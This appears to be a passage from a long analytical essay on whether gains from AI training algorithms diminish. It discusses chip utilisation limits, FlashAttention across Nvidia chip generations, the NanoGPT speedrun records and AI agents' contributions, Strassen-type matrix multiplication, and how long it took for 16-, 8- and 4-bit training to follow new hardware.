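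A program that runs at a share u of a chip's peak speed, its utilisation, can become at most 1/u times faster on that chip. At 40% utilisation the limit is 2.5 times, and at 75% it is 1.33 times. Returns therefore diminish within a hardware generation, because every improvement uses up part of a fixed total. The practical limit is lower. Shah and colleagues put well-tuned matrix multiplication on the H100 at 80% to 90% of peak speed, so a program already at 75% can realistically gain only 7% to 20%.

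### One matrix multiplication in nine versions

Careless code can be extremely far from the ceiling. Charles Leiserson and colleagues showed this in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020) by rewriting one matrix multiplication in stages on one machine. The table comes from a version of the experiment in MIT's performance engineering course. Every program performs the same 137 billion operations.

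| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler's optimisation settings | 55 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| Loops split among processor cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Work split into blocks that suit fast memory | 1.30 | 2.3× | 13% |
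| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23% |
| Programmer chooses the vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× | 42% |

(The course's own table lists a gain of 1.4 for the blocks, but the times imply 2.3.)

The order of the loops matters because the processor fetches neighbouring numbers from memory together, and the program stores each matrix row by row. A loop that moves along a row uses every number it fetches, while one that moves down a column may use only one number from each fetch. Georgia Tech (2024) teaches the same example, in which the better loop order cuts memory transfers by a factor of B, where B is how many numbers are in one fetch. Using all 18 of the machine's cores made the program 18 times faster, so almost none of the work had to run in sequence. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

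The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first. It is slightly faster than Intel's professional library, which took 0.41 seconds. Further tuning could make the last version at most 2.4 times faster. The largest of the eight gains was the fifth, so the gains did not shrink steadily.

Few people who train neural networks start from the top of that table. In the forum post *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices with plain Python loops, then with a single call to NumPy, a standard numerical library. The loops took more than two minutes and NumPy took about 40 milliseconds, making it over 3,000 times faster. Developers who use such libraries already have most of this gain, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much specialists can still improve AI training.

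### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

FlashAttention is a better guide, because specialists have rewritten it for each new generation of Nvidia chips. It is a series of programs, called kernels, that carry out attention on the chip. Attention is the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. It multiplies matrices to get a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and then multiplies matrices again. Softmax requires an exponential for every score.

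Earlier kernels wrote the whole table of scores to main memory and read it back. The first FlashAttention, from 2022, works through the table in tiles small enough for the fast memory on the chip, so it never stores the whole table. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it gives the same answer two to three times faster than the standard PyTorch implementation. Nvidia cites a speed-up of 7.6 times. Tri Dao's FlashAttention-2 spread the work more evenly across the chip, and he reported in 2023 that it reached 50% to 73% of the A100's peak.

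On the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to instructions written for the A100. The larger problem was that FlashAttention-2 mostly ran its steps in sequence, while the H100 could move data, multiply matrices and compute exponentials at the same time. FlashAttention-3 overlaps these steps. For example, one group of threads computes exponentials while another multiplies matrices. In one test, this change alone raised the speed from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With all its changes, FlashAttention-3 was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and reached 75% of the peak.

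The B200 lowered utilisation again. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues explain in *FlashAttention-4* that Nvidia more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the exponential units and the bandwidth of the fast on-chip memory almost unchanged. For one tile of the forward pass, the H100 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials, while the B200 needs 1,024 for each. A program that ran the two steps in sequence could keep the multiplication units busy at most 67% of the time on the H100 and 50% on the B200.

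FlashAttention-4 overlaps the two steps more fully. It also calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial formula, on arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle, and skips many small corrections to the running total. In the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model, the bottleneck is the fast on-chip memory. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that a tile needs 3,328 cycles of memory traffic but only 2,560 of multiplication, which caps utilisation at 77%. When two of the chip's processors share their data, the traffic falls to 2,688 cycles and the cap rises to 95%.

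| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | 50–73% | 35% | about 20% |
| FlashAttention-3 | – | 75% | cannot run |
| FlashAttention-4 | – | – | 71% |

The 20% is an estimate based on Nvidia's finding that FlashAttention-4 is 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200 for long texts. FlashAttention-3 cannot run on the B200 because that chip lacks the H100's matrix instructions.

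The B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times the H100's. Going by these utilisation figures, FlashAttention-2 runs only about 1.3 times as fast on the B200 as on the H100. But FlashAttention-4 on the B200 is about 2.2 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on the H100. Users of attention kernels therefore got most of the new chip's benefit only after specialists had rewritten the kernels.

Redesigning the kernel for the B200 gave a 3.6-fold gain, but gains since then have been much smaller. At 71% utilisation, faster execution could add at most a factor of 1.41. FlashAttention-4 was initially up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library, but the blog post *FlashAttention-4* reports that the latest version of the library performs about equally well. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that is 7.3% faster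 than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases. It was 13% faster in one kind of forward pass and 1.5% slower in another.

Hardware can also remove a bottleneck that programmers have worked hard to avoid. Nvidia doubled the speed of exponentials in the next version of the chip, Blackwell Ultra, and reports that this made attention up to 1.3 times faster in benchmarks.

### Whole training runs and AI-written kernels

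Speeding up a kernel shortens training only in proportion to the kernel's share of training time. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%.

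*AVO* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites kernels and keeps the improvements. It presents attention on Blackwell chips as a hard case, because improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep knowledge of the hardware, a broad search through strategies and a lot of repetitive debugging. AI agents can do this work without tiring, so they may reach the limit sooner than human programmers. But an agent that starts from FlashAttention-4 and keeps its operations has the same 1.41-fold limit as a human.

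MLPerf, an industry benchmark, times whole training runs. Companies compete in regular rounds to train the same models to a set standard as quickly as they can. Nvidia reports that, with 512 chips, its time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 269 minutes on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to 121 minutes on the newer Blackwell generation, a factor of 2.2.

Software gains on unchanged chips can be much smaller, but they vary widely. In June 2024, Nvidia reported that 512 H100s trained a GPT-3-sized model up to 27% faster than the same number had a year earlier. A Digital Citizen headline reports a fourfold improvement in the efficiency of GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips.

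Higher utilisation alone can make a program four times faster only if the program started at 25% of the chip's peak or less. On Llama 3.1 405B, the GB200 had already reached 1,960 trillion operations a second per chip in 2025. If that run used 8-bit numbers, this is about 44% of the peak, so higher utilisation could speed it up by a factor of at most 2.3. A fourfold gain from there would also need some other change, such as shorter numbers or fewer operations. MLPerf results combine the effects of utilisation and these other changes, so they are an unreliable measure of how efficiently programs use a chip.

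### Doing fewer operations

The ceiling applies only to a fixed set of operations, so a method that needs fewer operations can exceed it. In ordinary software, the savings can be very large. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a translation program that checked every possible pair of words against every sentence, which took about 90 trillion checks. Its programmer cut this to about 10 million by going through the sentences and counting only the pairs that occurred. Such opportunities are much rarer in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training a neural network and which mathematicians have studied for decades.

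In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each divided into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. If a program applies this method repeatedly to smaller blocks, the number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. For n = 1,024, the number falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million. But each round saves only one multiplication in eight and requires extra additions, which move a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so a program whose speed is limited by memory will gain nothing.

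*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses Strassen's method and similar ones only where a simple model of the chip predicts a benefit, and combines their additions with other steps to reduce memory traffic. On matrices from language models, it was 7.6% to 17.9% faster than the chip makers' libraries. Its reported speed mostly exceeded the chip's nominal peak, which is possible because that speed is based on the number of operations the standard method would have needed. In three complete AI models, it made the first stage, in which a model processes its input, 11% to 18% faster on average. These gains are close to the 14% that one round of Strassen's method could give at best.

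In theory, methods can do much better. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices can approach, and by 2026 the best proven upper bound on it had fallen only to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. In November, it published a proof that no exact method can go lower. It also published a version of the proof for methods that don't use division, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* explains that, under the November proof, multiplying the two matrices takes at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

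The new method does not help at the sizes used in machine learning. OpenAI's October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then did. Its basic step uses c multiplications to obtain c + 2 products of polynomials, one of them only in part. A larger c gives a lower exponent but a smaller saving at each step. By Pass's formula, the exponent can approach 2.37 with c = 10 and 2.26 with c = 100, but only when the step is repeated enough times on ever larger problems. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save time only on matrices far bigger than any in use.

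The lower bound is also too low to constrain current practice. For n = 4,096, the standard method needs 69 billion multiplications and Strassen's needs 14 billion if carried down to single numbers, while the proven lower bound is 67 million. Practical methods are still improving in small steps. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in 2025 AlphaEvolve multiplied 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. The bound also applies only to exact products of arbitrary matrices. Developers can avoid many of those products by changing the model, as they do with mixture-of-experts designs, and neither the chip's peak speed nor the 9/4 theorem limits how much compute this can save.

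## Do gains shrink when the task and the hardware stay fixed?

Developers who can change the model as well as the code have no fixed limit on their gains, but the gains may still shrink in practice. The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public test of this. Participants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to the same loss on the same kind of machine, and since 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under 80 seconds. Progress slowed sharply after the first few months, but training speed still almost doubled each year from early 2025 to mid-2026.

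### What the rules hold constant

Under the rules of Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model until its average loss on a fixed sample of web text is 3.28 or lower. Andrej Karpathy's re-creation of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants cannot change the training text, but they may change almost everything else. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average meets the target.

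Because the chips and the text are fixed, the gains cannot come from hardware, spending or better data. Measuring the time to reach one fixed loss also avoids distortion from the flattening of the loss curve near its floor.

The rules have changed slightly. After record 21, Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation. The ban and another timing change moved the record from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* contains a copy of an earlier version of the rules, which also limited models to 124 million active parameters per token. Jordan's February 2025 list does not include this limit.

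### From 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds

The table splits the contest at record 12 and at the timing change after record 21. Its averages are compound growth rates in training speed.

| Period | Records | Time (minutes) | Total gain | Gain per record | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 1–12 | 45 → 5.03 | 8.9× | 22% | 46% |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | 12–21 | 5.03 → 2.93 | 1.7× | 6% | 27% |
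| February 2025 to April 2026 | 21–82 | 3.00 → 1.36 | 2.2× | 1.3% | 6% |

In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported a time of 77.5 seconds, which brought the total gain to about 35-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of that gain came in the first six months. A logarithmic scale is right here because saving two seconds cut the time by less than 0.1% at the start and would cut it by more than 2% now.

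Progress was also uneven over time. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024, and then the record time fell from 24.9 to 5.03 minutes in less than seven weeks. It stayed close to three minutes for most of the first eight months of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists the 16 changes that then lowered it. By its rough estimates, none saved more than 4 seconds, but together they saved about 28.

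A statistical test for a break in the trend tries every possible dividing point and picks the one where two separate lines fit best. Applied to the logarithms of record time and record number, it puts the break at record 12. Each doubling of the number of records cut the time by about 43% before the break and about 31% after it. The test measures progress per record, not per month or per hour of work.

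The fitted curve also implies that the gain per record kept shrinking after the break, from about 2.7% around record 20 to 0.7% around record 80. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the average gain had stayed steady since early 2025. Records 78 to 82 averaged about 1.1%, which fits METR's finding better than it fits the curve, but five records are weak evidence.

### Where the gains came from

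Most of the large steps came early:

| Record | Main change | Time (minutes) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of word positions | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
| 3 | Muon optimiser | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 5 | Several newer design choices, including a different activation function | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× |
| 9 | Shortcut connections and other adjustments | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32× |
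| 10 | 16-bit numbers for values passed between layers | 8.2 → 7.8 | 1.05× |
| 12 | FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× |
| 18 | One limit on the model's outputs lowered from 30 to 15 | 3.57 → 3.40 | 1.05× |
| 19 | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, further tuning | 3.40 → 3.14 | 1.08× |

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, is an optimiser: it turns the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, into an update of the model. The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix, G, and is usually much larger in some directions than in others. Muon makes the update about equally large in every direction. If G = USVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds these sizes (the singular values), the ideal update is UVᵀ.

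Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon scales G down to a matrix X and repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each step changes a singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Repeating the step quickly brings the values into a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1, and Jordan found that the remaining differences hardly mattered. With Muon, the model learned about 1.5 times as much from each training example, and the running time rose by less than 2%.

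Record 12 needed much less invention because the contestant mainly adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for running custom attention patterns efficiently.

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records with help from an AI coding tool. Ideas that contestants imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest another 1.6 times. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions.

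The early pace therefore partly reflects a backlog of unused ideas. Karpathy's baseline was essentially a 2019 design with efficient code and better data, so contestants could draw on five years of published research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the contest's gains over the years since GPT-2 and gets a factor of about 1.6 a year. Between February 2025 and June 2026, training speed rose by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Gains shrank once the backlog had gone, but they didn't fall below the long-run pace for models of this size.

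Most of the saving came from doing fewer operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that all other improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1, probably because the baseline's code was already efficient. Limits on chip utilisation therefore explain little of the slowdown.

### Did each gain take more work?

Gains per record can shrink without returns to effort falling, if each record also takes less work. METR (2026) estimated the hours spent on the 82 records up to April 2026. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours for every record from its code and discussion, then multiplied the estimates by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the contributors' hours.

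By this measure, each 1% cost about $200 of labour before record 19 and about $2,500, or 16 hours, afterwards. The cost then stayed roughly flat while training time fell by 57%. METR relates this to a standard model of research:

growth rate of efficiency = R·A^(−β)

R is research effort and A is the efficiency already achieved. If β is 1, the work needed for the next 1% gain in efficiency doubles each time efficiency doubles, and if β is 0, it stays the same. Efficiency roughly doubled after record 19 with no clear rise in the work needed for each further gain, which implies that β was close to 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

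The evidence that improvements take a constant amount of effort is weak. The AI model's estimates barely agreed with the contributors' own. For one record, a contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about 7. Both contributors also said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and failures leave little trace in the final code. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the number of failures should rise first, and this method could easily miss that rise. The estimate also excludes about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, which is large compared with METR's total of 1,650 hours.

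### Why gains shrink

Contestants naturally try easy ideas first. METR's AI model estimated that an imported idea took about 2 hours for each 1% gained, and an invented one about eight times as long. As contestants run out of ideas to import, the average time for each 1% gained should rise.

Mature methods are also hard to replace. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes how three Yale students tested a couple of dozen changes to find one that saved 0.6 seconds. Several newer optimisers failed because they needed more than the available 1,500 or so training steps to warm up. New learning-rate schedules did worse than one that others had already tuned by hand. When the students made the sharpness of each part of the model's attention trainable, training returned every setting to about its original value within 200 steps.

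One improvement can also make another redundant. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes AI agents working on the contest's separate track, which counts training steps instead of time. One agent, Kimi K3, deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new form of normalisation had made them useless.

Fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time as runs get shorter. One second of start-up time was 0.04% of the first record and would be 1.3% of a 77.5-second run. Small gains are also harder to verify, because random differences between runs can hide them. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it with the same confidence.

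### What renews them

A new idea can make others possible. After contestants adopted FlexAttention in record 12, they gradually widened the span of text the model could attend to during training (record 13), then introduced a more efficient sliding window (record 16) and a mixture of long and short spans (record 20). They also set several later records by improving Muon or dividing its work among the chips.

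The change that worked for the Yale students added something new instead of replacing a tuned part. The output y of an attention layer includes a component that repeats information about the current token, which the model already has. If v̂ is the direction of that token's own value vector, the change removes part of the repetition:

y ← y − tanh(α)·⟨y, v̂⟩·v̂

The model learns a separate α for each of 36 parts of its attention, starting from 0, where the change has no effect. The learned values differed widely, so the old recipe, which in effect kept every α at 0, was not optimal. Training needed 30 fewer steps, which saved 1.64 seconds on the students' test machine, but the extra calculation added back 1.09 seconds, for a net saving of 0.55 seconds. djdumpling points out that replacing a part is harder than adding one, because the replacement has to beat something people have tuned for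 months.

More effort also helps. FlashAttention-3 came out in 2024, but contestants didn't adopt it until record 29, during the recovery of late 2025, when it saved about 3 seconds. At least part of the earlier stall therefore came from a lack of effort rather than a lack of ideas. METR's contributors said that good ideas became scarcer, but their own tools and intuition improved.

### What AI agents add

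The official history credited four of the first 77 records partly to AI agents. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but noted that they didn't differ much from recent human records. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

Starting from record 78, METR then ran agents based on six models, spending up to $10,000 on each. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were only noise. At METR's estimate of $2,500 for each 1%, human contributors would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The agents did better than people only on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. METR considers its set-up inefficient because experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs.

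Recursive's system did better and cut the record by nearly 3%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Prime Intellect gave 18 models up to eight days each on the track that counts steps, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the best human result of 2,600. It saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next week or so, so a single agent's progress slowed quickly.

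None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect found that agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. So in both studies, the agents mainly helped exploit known ideas faster. Returns could therefore diminish sooner unless agents also start to supply new ideas.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

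The contest's model is tiny by current standards, so gains made on it may not carry over to larger models. Jordan expects some of the methods to fail at larger scale, including the limit on the model's outputs that contestants tuned in record 18. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that some tricks may work only at one model size.

The available tests suggest that much of the gain on the small model carries over to larger ones. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the larger GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. This 2.5-fold saving is somewhat less than the roughly 3.5-fold gain on the small model at the time. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements to his small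 model nanochat came from the speedrun.

Even if individual methods transfer well to large models, the pattern of returns may be different there. Contestants can test an idea in under two minutes, while developers of frontier models may need an expensive run to confirm one. Methods that help only at large scale would also never show up in the contest.

### Other long-running contests

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the speedrun with six other records of algorithmic progress. It looks for signs that AI had sped up discovery by August 2026 and finds no clear acceleration in any of the seven. The same data show that the pace of mature fields varies a great deal:

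| Series | What stays fixed | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | Machine, time limit and opponent | About 50 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2026 |
| Gurobi mixed-integer solver | Machine and problems | 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% faster in the annual releases from 2022 to 2025 |
| CIFAR-10 image classification | One A100 chip and 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the latest confirmed record by about 23% |
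| Hutter Prize for text compression | Text and limits on computing | No new record since October 2023 |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Mathematical problem | Six improvements after 2010 lowered the bound by only 0.0024 |

Stockfish has improved steadily for 13 years, so gains don't always shrink when the task and hardware stay fixed. But Gurobi's recent gains are much smaller than the yearly doubling that Katja Grace reported in 2013 for some solvers of the same kind. METR used agents to collect the data and warns that errors probably remain. METR also counts only public discoveries, so it would miss any faster progress inside AI companies.

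METR's note predates OpenAI's October 2026 proof, described in the previous section, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25. That result lowered the bound by about 0.12, roughly 50 times as much as the six earlier improvements combined. So a long run of shrinking gains is weak evidence that little remains to be found.

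## Why do new algorithms follow new hardware, and how soon is a new chip's potential used?

Computer hardware became about a million times cheaper over four decades, and in several fields algorithms improved at a similar rate. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why the rates were so similar, even though large companies develop chips through closely coordinated research while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

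Hanson relied on Katja Grace's data and a few older comparisons. One production-planning problem could be solved 43 million times faster after 15 years, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. In simulations of many bodies attracting one another, hardware contributed a factor of 10^7 over 30 years and software 10^10. On a logarithmic scale, software contributed about one and a half times as much as hardware in both cases.

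### Ideas that wait for machines

Hanson considered four explanations and preferred the one in which there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. Another was that digital technologies simply improve quickly, but many of them don't. A third was that better programming tools drive progress in both hardware and algorithms, but specialists in both fields give tools little of the credit. The last was that new algorithms make each new generation of chips possible, but Hanson had never heard the history told that way.

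He later added a variant in which people already know the better algorithm, but it has a large overhead. Suppose an old method takes n³ operations for a problem of size n, and a new one takes 1,000n². At n = 100 the new method needs ten times as many operations as the old one, and at n = 10,000 it needs a tenth as many. Once computers can handle problems larger than n = 1,000, the new method becomes the better choice without any further discovery.

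The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM fits this variant. The curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply that if training compute grows fivefold a year, this advantage grows by a factor of 5^0.39 ≈ 1.9 a year. The advantage therefore grows with compute, but more slowly, and better chips are only part of the cause because most of the growth in compute came from spending.

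By 2013, improvement had slowed for single processor cores but not for parallel hardware. Hanson predicted from his explanation that progress would also slow for serial algorithms but not for parallel ones. The evidence is mixed. Gurobi's yearly gains have shrunk while graphics processors have become more useful for linear programming, which fits his prediction. But Stockfish, which runs on ordinary processors, has kept improving steadily. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network whose training is highly parallel.

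### The case for rapid exhaustion

If ideas wait for machines, a new chip should release a batch of them. The argument that researchers use up the batch within a few years has four premises:

- A faster chip makes experiments cheaper, so researchers can test more ideas.
- Many researchers get the same chip at about the same time.
- They find the ideas that suit it best first.
- The remaining ideas yield less, until another chip arrives.

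The best evidence on the cost of experiments comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed more than minimal compute, the number of operations used in the original experiments grew 2.5-fold a year. Hardware performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth came from spending more. Cheaper chips let researchers test more ideas, but so does a larger budget, without the wait for a new generation of chips.

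Access to chips is less equal than the argument requires. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight P100 chips. If the trend in Barnett's data continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, which few groups can afford. New chips also arrive gradually. Buyers were still mostly getting H100s in mid-2024, more than two years after Nvidia announced them.

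Researchers also cannot always tell which ideas suit a chip best. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes for training with 4-bit numbers. The recipes' ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better early on. Researchers who rely on short training runs may therefore be slow to find the best ideas.

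The NanoGPT speedrun gives some support to the premise that remaining ideas yield less. Gains slowed once contestants had used the backlog of published ideas, but continued for at least another year and a half on the same chips.

### AlexNet and the transformer

AlexNet appeared about two years after the chip it ran on, but more than twenty years after the main ideas behind it. Researchers invented and reinvented backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each parameter, between the 1960s and the 1980s. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks. Ordinary processors did the necessary matrix multiplications largely in sequence, while graphics chips, designed for games, could do much of the work at once.

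Nvidia released CUDA, its tool for programming graphics chips, in 2007, and the GTX 580 gaming card in November 2010. AlexNet's developers trained it on two of these cards and won the ImageNet competition in autumn 2012. Besides faster chips, they also needed the ImageNet photographs, which became available only in 2009.

The transformer also suited parallel chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* explains that an LSTM must process a text of n tokens in n successive steps. A transformer needs a fixed number of successive steps, although its total work on comparing tokens grows with n². A text of 1,000 tokens requires up to a million comparisons, but a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do many of them at the same time. The paper that introduced the transformer appeared in June 2017, 14 months after Nvidia announced the P100.

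Older chips could probably have trained the basic transformer, which took about 3.3 × 10^18 operations. AlexNet's two cards had a combined peak of about 3.2 trillion operations a second. If the model had fitted in their memory, training would have taken 12 days at full speed and perhaps a month or more in practice. But Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, which at full speed would take five days on the eight P100s and nearly five months on AlexNet's cards. The newer chips therefore helped more with finding the design than with using it, which supports Hanson's preferred explanation.

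### Shorter numbers on successive chips

Number formats give a cleaner measure of the lag, because we can date when a chip began to support a format. Shorter formats are harder to use because they round more coarsely. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns, an 8-bit format has 256 and a 4-bit format has 16.

Methods for 16-bit training quickly followed the hardware. Nvidia announced the V100, its first chip with tensor cores, in May 2017. That October, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) showed in *Mixed Precision Training* how to train with 16-bit numbers without losing accuracy. They kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small updates would not vanish, and added up products in 32 bits. They also multiplied the loss by a constant to keep very small gradients from rounding to zero. The lag was short partly because the team included Nvidia engineers.

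Training in 8 bits took longer to come into use, although researchers had studied it since 2018, according to *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023). Nvidia announced the H100, which supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, in March 2022, and published a standard for the format with Arm and Intel that September. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends a version with finer steps for parameters and activations (the values passed between layers) and one with a wider range for gradients.

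The start-up Inflection AI was an early user of 8-bit training. Its November 2023 announcement, *Inflection-2*, describes a run of about 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s in a mixture of 8-bit and higher precision. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the better-known case. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no large open-source model had used it before. DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scaling factors. It also moved running totals to 32 bits at frequent intervals, because the chip's own totals were too imprecise. In tests on smaller models, these methods kept the loss within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

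*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) says DeepSeek's need for custom code confirms that earlier 8-bit methods were not economically viable. Inflection's run suggests that this claim is too strong, although Inflection did not publish a cost comparison. In September 2025, *InfiR2* (2025) still called a 16-bit format the standard for large-scale training, while Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) described 8-bit training as widely adopted. Nvidia has an interest in describing it that way, but by either description adoption was incomplete three and a half years after the H100's announcement.

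Training in four bits is harder still, because Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Every block of 16 numbers therefore shares a scaling factor. If the largest number in a block is 12, the factor is 2, and a value of 5 is scaled to 2.5, which must be rounded to 2 or 3. Always rounding the same way would introduce a bias that builds up over training, so Nvidia's recipe rounds gradients up or down at random, which keeps them correct on average.

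Nvidia used this recipe to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, 18 months after announcing the Blackwell generation in March 2024. By June 2026 it had trained a 550-billion-parameter model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), keeping the last 15% of the network, among other parts, in higher precision. Keeping some layers in higher precision still seems necessary, because when Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

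| Chip and date of announcement | Effective use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 580, November 2010 | AlexNet, autumn 2012 | About 23 months |
| P100, April 2016 | Transformer, June 2017 | 14 months |
| V100, May 2017 | Published 16-bit method, October 2017 | 5 months |
| H100, March 2022 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 20 months |
| H100, March 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 33 months |
| Blackwell, March 2024 | 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model, September 2025 | 18 months |
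| Blackwell, March 2024 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 27 months |

A published method is an easier milestone than a finished large model, so the table exaggerates how much the lag has grown since the V100. The lags would also be several months shorter if measured from each chip's first deliveries.

### Using a format is not the same as using it up

A developer can adopt a number format and still get only part of its potential speed-up. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is nominally twice as fast as 16-bit, but Nvidia found that whole training runs were 1.30 times as fast for a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.53 times as fast for one with 405 billion.

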